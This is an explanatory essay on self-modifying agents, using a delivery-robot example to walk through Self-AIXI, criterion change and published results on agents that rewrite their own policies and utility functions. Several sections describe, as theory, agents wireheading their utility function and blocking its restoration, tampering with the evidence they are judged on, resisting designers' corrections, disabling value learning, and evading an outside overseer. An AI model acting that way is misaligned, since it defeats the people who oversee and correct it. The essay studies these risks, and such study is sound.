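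Self-AIXI has a collection of policies that might describe its own behaviour, and gives each a weight. When it acts, the policies that gave that action a high probability gain weight. Its forecast of its own next action is the weighted average

ζ(a | h) = Σ w(π | h) × π(a | h),

where *h* is everything that has happened so far, π is a policy in the collection and *w* is its weight. For each action now open to it, Self-AIXI estimates the reward that would follow if it took that action and afterwards behaved as ζ predicts. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

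Suppose the delivery robot can take an ordinary road worth 8 or a bridge road that leads to a fork. The left branch of the fork is worth 10 and the right branch 2. The robot has two equally weighted descriptions of itself, one of a careful robot that picks the better branch nine times in ten and one of a careless robot that picks it half the time. It therefore expects to choose well with probability 0.7, and values the bridge road at

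0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6.

The robot takes the ordinary road. Later it chooses well at a similar fork elsewhere, which raises the weight of the careful description from 0.5 to 0.64. Its forecast of a good choice is now 0.757, which makes the bridge road worth 8.06, so the robot takes that road next time.

A planner like AIXI would have valued the bridge road at 10 from the start, because it would have planned to turn left. Self-AIXI at first underestimates how well it will choose, since on reaching the fork it would compare the two branches and take the better one. By its own estimates, each choice it makes is at least as good as the habitual choice it predicted. As the record of these choices grows, its forecasts improve, and so do the choices based on them.

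Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. They compare the method with game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which train a neural network to predict the moves their search selects and then use those predictions to guide the search.

The bridge road shows why such a proof needs assumptions. If the robot never met a similar fork, it would keep taking the ordinary road and never collect the evidence needed to correct its forecast. The collection of policies also has to contain the agent's actual policy or something close to it. This condition is demanding because Self-AIXI is not computable, so a collection of computable policies does not include it.

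Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to address this gap in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct a class of strategies that includes all computable strategies and the best responses to beliefs about that class, so agents that reason about the class can belong to it. They apply this work to self-predicting policies that avoid planning, among other things.

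Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further by having an agent predict both its own actions and its observations, as parts of one world. The agent is then uncertain about itself in the same way as about its surroundings. Its own choice becomes evidence about what other agents running similar programs will do, which allows forms of cooperation that agents modelled as separate from their environment can't reach. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its choice as such evidence, since choosing to cooperate need not cause anyone else to do so. Both works concern idealised agents with far more computation than any robot has.

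### Forecasting a change before making it

A self-model lets a system estimate a change's effects before adopting it. The success-story algorithm needs a period of real deliveries under the new policy, and testing a copy requires tasks and computing time. A coarse self-model can produce a forecast in a moment, and the system can use it to reject a harmful change before it does any damage.

A rough self-model can therefore be useful for filtering changes before better tests. Suppose an agent proposes 20 changes, of which 4 are good, and testing them all costs $7,000, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine. If the self-model lets through 80 per cent of the good changes and 30 per cent of the bad ones, about 8 remain, and testing them costs $2,800. On average, the self-model wrongly rejects 0.8 of the 4 good changes.

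The agent can also check its self-model by comparing the forecast with the result. If the robot predicts a saving of eight minutes and measures three, either the model is wrong or the traffic has changed. But it can compare the two only for changes it tries. If a wrong forecast leads the robot to reject a good change, it keeps its old method and sees nothing that contradicts the forecast, like the Self-AIXI robot that never reached the fork. To find such errors, it has to occasionally test some rejected changes on a copy.

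Comparing the prediction with the result fails in a different way when the model omits the variable that matters. The robot's model predicts that a shorter search will save eight minutes, and it does. But the shorter search also cuts off the download of bridge closures, which the model leaves out, so running the model again with better figures would give the same favourable forecast. The late parcels are evidence against the change, but the robot will use that evidence only if its criterion counts late parcels.

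## What happens when the standard of judgement can also be changed?

A delivery robot that ignores late parcels could correct this by changing its criterion. The methods described so far keep the criterion fixed. Designers chose the benchmark tasks on which agents tested their copies, and the success-story algorithm always compares rates of reward. If the robot can rewrite its criterion too, it needs some standard for judging the rewrite, and it would normally use the criterion it is about to replace.

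### Four depths of change

Koch sorts self-modifying systems into four regimes according to the deepest thing they change:

- **fixed**: the system acts but changes nothing about how it works, like the robot on an ordinary afternoon;
- **local**: it changes a low-level rule, such as how long it expects a particular street to take;
- **structural**: it changes a rule that controls other rules, or the mechanism that revises them, such as the routine that sets its search limit;
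- **evaluative**: it changes the criterion by which it keeps or rejects changes.

Behaviour alone may not reveal which regime a system is in, so Koch suggests testing it on new tasks. If the robot has only updated its street times, it will learn the streets of a second city at the same pace as before. If it has changed how it learns, it will learn them at a different pace.

A system can undergo a deep change without self-knowledge. Koch calls a modification reflexive if the system's representation of what it is changing helps to bring the change about, and blind otherwise. For example, a routine that frees memory might delete the robot's definition of a late parcel. This blind modification would change the robot's criterion, even though no part of the robot had represented the definition as a criterion.

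Koch finds no uncontroversial example of the evaluative regime in current AI, where people generally set the criterion from outside the system. Koch treats even the idea that humans deliberately revise an ultimate criterion as a hypothesis, and offers psychotherapy and changes of preference as suggestive cases.

His main claim about such revisions is that every definite judgement needs something that stays fixed while the system makes it. He calls this **local evaluative closure**. The robot can hold "average minutes" fixed on Monday to compare two search limits, then hold customers' complaints fixed on Tuesday to ask whether average minutes was a good measure. Nothing has to stay fixed for longer than one judgement, so the robot doesn't need an ultimate criterion before it can judge anything. But any assurance it gets depends on whatever it held fixed at the time, and it can't examine everything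 at once.

### Three possible judges of a new criterion

Suppose the robot carries 100 parcels a day. Cutting the search from forty seconds to ten shortened its round from 180 minutes to 172 but made three parcels late instead of one. The robot's current criterion counts only the minutes a round takes, and its designers propose a new one that adds five minutes for each late parcel.

| Daily score (lower is better) | Present criterion | Proposed criterion |
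|---|---|---|
| Ten-second search | 172 | 187 |
| Forty-second search | 180 | 185 |

A robot with the proposed criterion would return to the forty-second search. The robot should reject the proposal if it judges by the present criterion, which counts this as making each day eight minutes worse, but accept it if it judges by the proposed one, which counts it as making each day two minutes better.

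If the robot uses its present criterion, it can approve only replacements that serve its present goal, so any mistake in that goal carries over into the verdict. If it uses the proposed criterion, approval means very little, because a criterion that gives every day a perfect score would pass the same test.

The robot could turn to a third standard, such as the depot's profit. Profit may well settle the matter, but the robot then needs a reason to trust it. Koch adds that the robot would also have to make clear how profit relates to the old standard. If profit was always the aim, minutes were only a rough measure of it, and the robot has corrected the measurement without changing its aim. Otherwise, the robot has replaced two contested criteria with a third.

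Koch calls this difficulty the evaluative lock. He doesn't claim to have a way out of it, and his principle of local closure implies that no choice of judge can remove it entirely.

### Three ways to value one's own future

Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions still pursue them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

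In their model, an agent can choose its next policy or its next criterion at every step, along with an ordinary action. The criterion is a utility function *u*, which scores each day between 0 and 1. The agent maximises

E[u(day 1) + γ u(day 2) + γ² u(day 3) + …],

where γ is a number below 1 that makes each day count for less than the one before. If the agent can change, the formula is ambiguous. Someone has to specify which utility function scores the later days, and which policy the agent expects to follow on them.

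- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future day by the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function and assumes that it will keep following its present policy.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its changed self will actually do.

Suppose the robot's utility for a day is the share of parcels it delivers on time, which is normally 0.9. It discovers a command that would replace this utility function with one that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to leave the depot, so assume it would stay there. Over ten days, ignoring γ, the three agents value the options as follows.

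| Agent | Keep the utility function | Switch to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 |
| Realistic | 9 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot switches, because its later self will be perfectly satisfied. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent, adopting a utility function that always gives the maximum value is an optimal policy in every situation. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. From then on, it only needs to prevent anyone from restoring the old one. They think the worst outcome would be an agent that cares only about survival, though the agent might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

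The ignorant robot expects to go on delivering parcels whether or not it switches utility functions, so it has no reason to prefer either option and may disable itself by accident. The realistic robot predicts that switching would lead to ten days without deliveries, so it keeps its utility function.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later installs will choose equally well by the original utility function, in all the situations it actually reaches. Designers therefore don't need a blanket penalty on self-modification, which would discourage the agent even from adopting a faster subroutine that leaves its behaviour essentially the same. Hibbard had earlier proved only that *some* optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents, so his proof gave designers much less protection.

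The result has limits. Everitt and colleagues measure success by the original utility function, and they admit that the realistic agent's good performance by that measure is "nearly tautological". They also assume that the agent knows what each modification would do. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the evidence it evaluates. A realistic chess-playing agent won't change its goal of receiving reward, but it may alter the chess program to get reward without winning.

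### Small errors that grow

The proof also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped this assumption and studied four imperfections:

- the agent makes slightly suboptimal choices;
- its utility function is slightly wrong;
- its beliefs about the environment are slightly wrong;
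- it discounts the future too heavily.

They asked how much an agent could lose from a given day onwards, compared with the best it could do from that day. If the agent chooses imperfectly, self-modification can make this loss grow exponentially. If it always chooses what it judges best, its loss has a limit that stays the same over time, even if it has any or all of the other three imperfections.

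The difference comes from discounting. Suppose the robot can earn up to 1 a day and γ is 0.9, so that all its future days are worth at most 10 in total. Suppose also that its choices can fall short of the best by up to 0.1. It considers a chain of policies in which each day's policy installs the next. The first 44 work perfectly, and every policy from day 45 onwards leaves the robot in the depot.

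On day 1, everything from day 45 onwards is worth 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097. Losing that is within the robot's margin of error, so the robot may start the chain. On day 45, those days are worth 10, and the robot loses all of that value.

A robot that couldn't modify itself would have to choose again on day 45, and its error, measured from that day, would again be at most 0.1. The self-modifying robot has already replaced the policy that would have made this choice. In general, if the robot can fall short by ε on day 1, then on day *t* its average loss can be as large as

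ε / γᵗ⁻¹,

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit.

By contrast, a robot that always chooses perfectly according to a wrong utility function will install only policies that are also perfect by that function, so the mistake passes unchanged from one version to the next. The table compares three imperfections using the formulas of Tětek and colleagues, again with γ = 0.9.

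| Imperfection | Greatest loss from day 1 | From day 21 | From day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices fall short by up to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Each day's utility is wrong by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Predicted probabilities are wrong by up to one percentage point | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The sizes of the errors are arbitrary, so the rows show which losses grow but not which imperfection matters most. A constant loss can also be large, as it is with the wrong beliefs. Heavier discounting makes the losses grow faster, because the agent then gives even less weight to distant damage.

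These are worst cases. The theorem shows that the designers can't rule out a slightly careless robot choosing the chain that ends in the depot, not that it will. In the model, the agent can make any modification at any time and nobody can intervene. Someone who really cares less about later days also has little to worry about, because the loss measured from day 1 never exceeds 0.1. The result matters to designers who want the robot to work well for years and introduced γ only to make its planning manageable.

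Telling the robot that it is imperfect might make it more cautious, but Tětek and colleagues point out that in their model the robot's reasoning about its imperfection would be subject to the same errors.

### Keeping the first mistake

An agent that protects its standard of judgement also protects any flaws in that standard. The realistic robot that counts only minutes will reject the penalty for late parcels whenever anyone proposes it, because each day would be eight minutes worse by its present standard. It will also resist designers who try to impose the penalty. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance to correction as the realistic agent's main risk.

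Some designers would like an agent to learn what people value and update its utility function as it goes. If the agent is realistic, it will have a reason to turn this learning off, because each update would leave a later version pursuing a different goal from its present one. An agent may also stop exploring for a similar reason. A robot that sometimes tries an unfamiliar street to improve its map will usually expect a slower trip, so it may remove the rule that makes it explore.

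The problem with learning depends on what the designers leave uncertain. They could give the robot the fixed goal "deliver parcels in the way customers prefer" and let it learn what customers prefer. Its beliefs would then change while its criterion stayed the same, and a realistic robot would welcome the information. This is sensible wherever designers can state such a goal. But the goal, though more general, is still fixed, and a mistake in it would be just as hard to remove. If customers prefer deliveries that endanger cyclists, for example, the robot has no standard by which to object.

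### A standard that nobody can foresee

The realistic agent has to predict what its changed self will do. The philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about the difficulty of such predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, an experience is transformative if it teaches people something they could only learn by having it and also changes their core preferences or goals. Paul's main example is becoming a parent, and another is the fictional choice to become a vampire.

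Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't know what parenthood will be like, so they can't give it the value that standard decision theory requires. Even a value that seemed right beforehand might be wrong afterwards, because the parent may want different things. Bykvist asks whether to consult the career-driven person who is deciding or the family-oriented person they would become.

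Koch treats such choices as a limiting case of criterion change. People can commit to an experience knowing that it will change their standards in ways they can't predict. The commitment makes the change possible but doesn't show that the new standards are better.

Several critics think Paul exaggerates the ignorance involved. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that partial knowledge is often enough to estimate how desirable an experience would be. In one of their examples, nobody who has looked into a mystery box can describe what they saw, but they all enjoyed looking, so it seems reasonable to look.

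This works if people judge the experience afterwards by roughly the standards they had before it, but it is less convincing when those standards have changed. Every robot that has adopted the "always 1" function would report complete satisfaction, which gives another robot no reason to adopt it. Bykvist (2015), in a review of *Transformative Experience*, similarly argues that coarse evidence from other people can support reasonable estimates of one's future responses, and that the change in values is the deeper problem.

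Paul proposes asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, good or bad. Bykvist objects that many people, including himself, don't care about such discoveries. This approach would also be dangerous for a machine that can modify itself, since every untried criterion offers something to discover.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise. The decision maker estimates how likely each set of future preferences is, gives weights to past, present and future selves, and picks the option with the best weighted total. In the delivery example, the forty-second search is eight minutes worse by the present criterion and two minutes better by the proposed one, so this method picks it only if the proposed criterion gets more than 80 per cent of the weight.

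The calculation is clear once the weights are given, but the weights decide the outcome, and somebody has to choose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports two objections by Paul: that Pettigrew's method treats one's future self as another person, and that it assumes scores by different standards are comparable. The first objection matters less for the robot, because its owner doesn't need to identify with its later versions. The second applies in full, because a "minute" in the proposed criterion includes a penalty that somebody had to set at five.

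### Trials, small steps and outside judges

Unlike a prospective parent, a program can often try a new standard on a copy of itself, which Koch mentions as one way for a criterion to evolve. The robot gives a copy the proposed criterion, lets it run in isolation, and judges the results by its current criterion. It would discard a copy with the "always 1" function, because that copy would stay in the simulated depot.

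The trial replaces a guess about the changed agent with an observation, so it reduces the ignorance that concerned Paul. But a short trial may miss a gradual change. A 30-day trial would not reveal the problem in the chain of policies that fails on day 45. The trial also doesn't settle which judge to use. The copy that penalises lateness would take 180 minutes a day, and the robot would reject it along with the useless copy.

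Small, reversible steps limit the damage of any single change, so they suit an agent that suspects its criterion is wrong but doesn't know how. But each version compares the next step only with its own standard, so a large change can build up unnoticed. If the robot allows one more minute each week before it counts a parcel as late, after a year it accepts parcels that are 52 minutes later than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives love as a similar example, in which no smile, coffee or dinner is transformative in itself, but after decades the people involved may have changed in ways they could never have imagined.

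The robot can detect this drift by comparing each new version of its criterion with a stored copy of the original as well as with last week's version. It then has to decide how far from the original it may go, and a wider limit lets it correct more of its first mistakes but gives it less protection. A change is also reversible only while somebody wants to reverse it. Even if the old code is still in storage, the robot may see no reason to restore it when judging by its new criterion.

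Someone outside the agent can preserve that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian aristocrat with socialist ideals. He expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will change him, so he tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think he has ceased to exist. She can then hold his later self to a standard he has given up. This protects him from corruption, but it would equally hinder a well-founded change of mind.

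An outside judge doesn't have to apply the old standard. The depot's manager receives the complaints about late parcels, so she can approve a penalty that the robot would reject. Of the three remedies, only this one can bring in a consideration that the robot's criterion leaves out. But a realistic robot has an incentive to evade her, because her correction would add eight minutes to every day. She therefore needs control that the robot can't remove. Tětek and colleagues leave such control out of their model and think that building it robustly for powerful AI is far from a solved problem.

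She also needs her own source of evidence. If she relies only on the robot's log to learn how deliveries are going, and the log records only the time taken, she will see that the round is eight minutes faster and have no reason to intervene.
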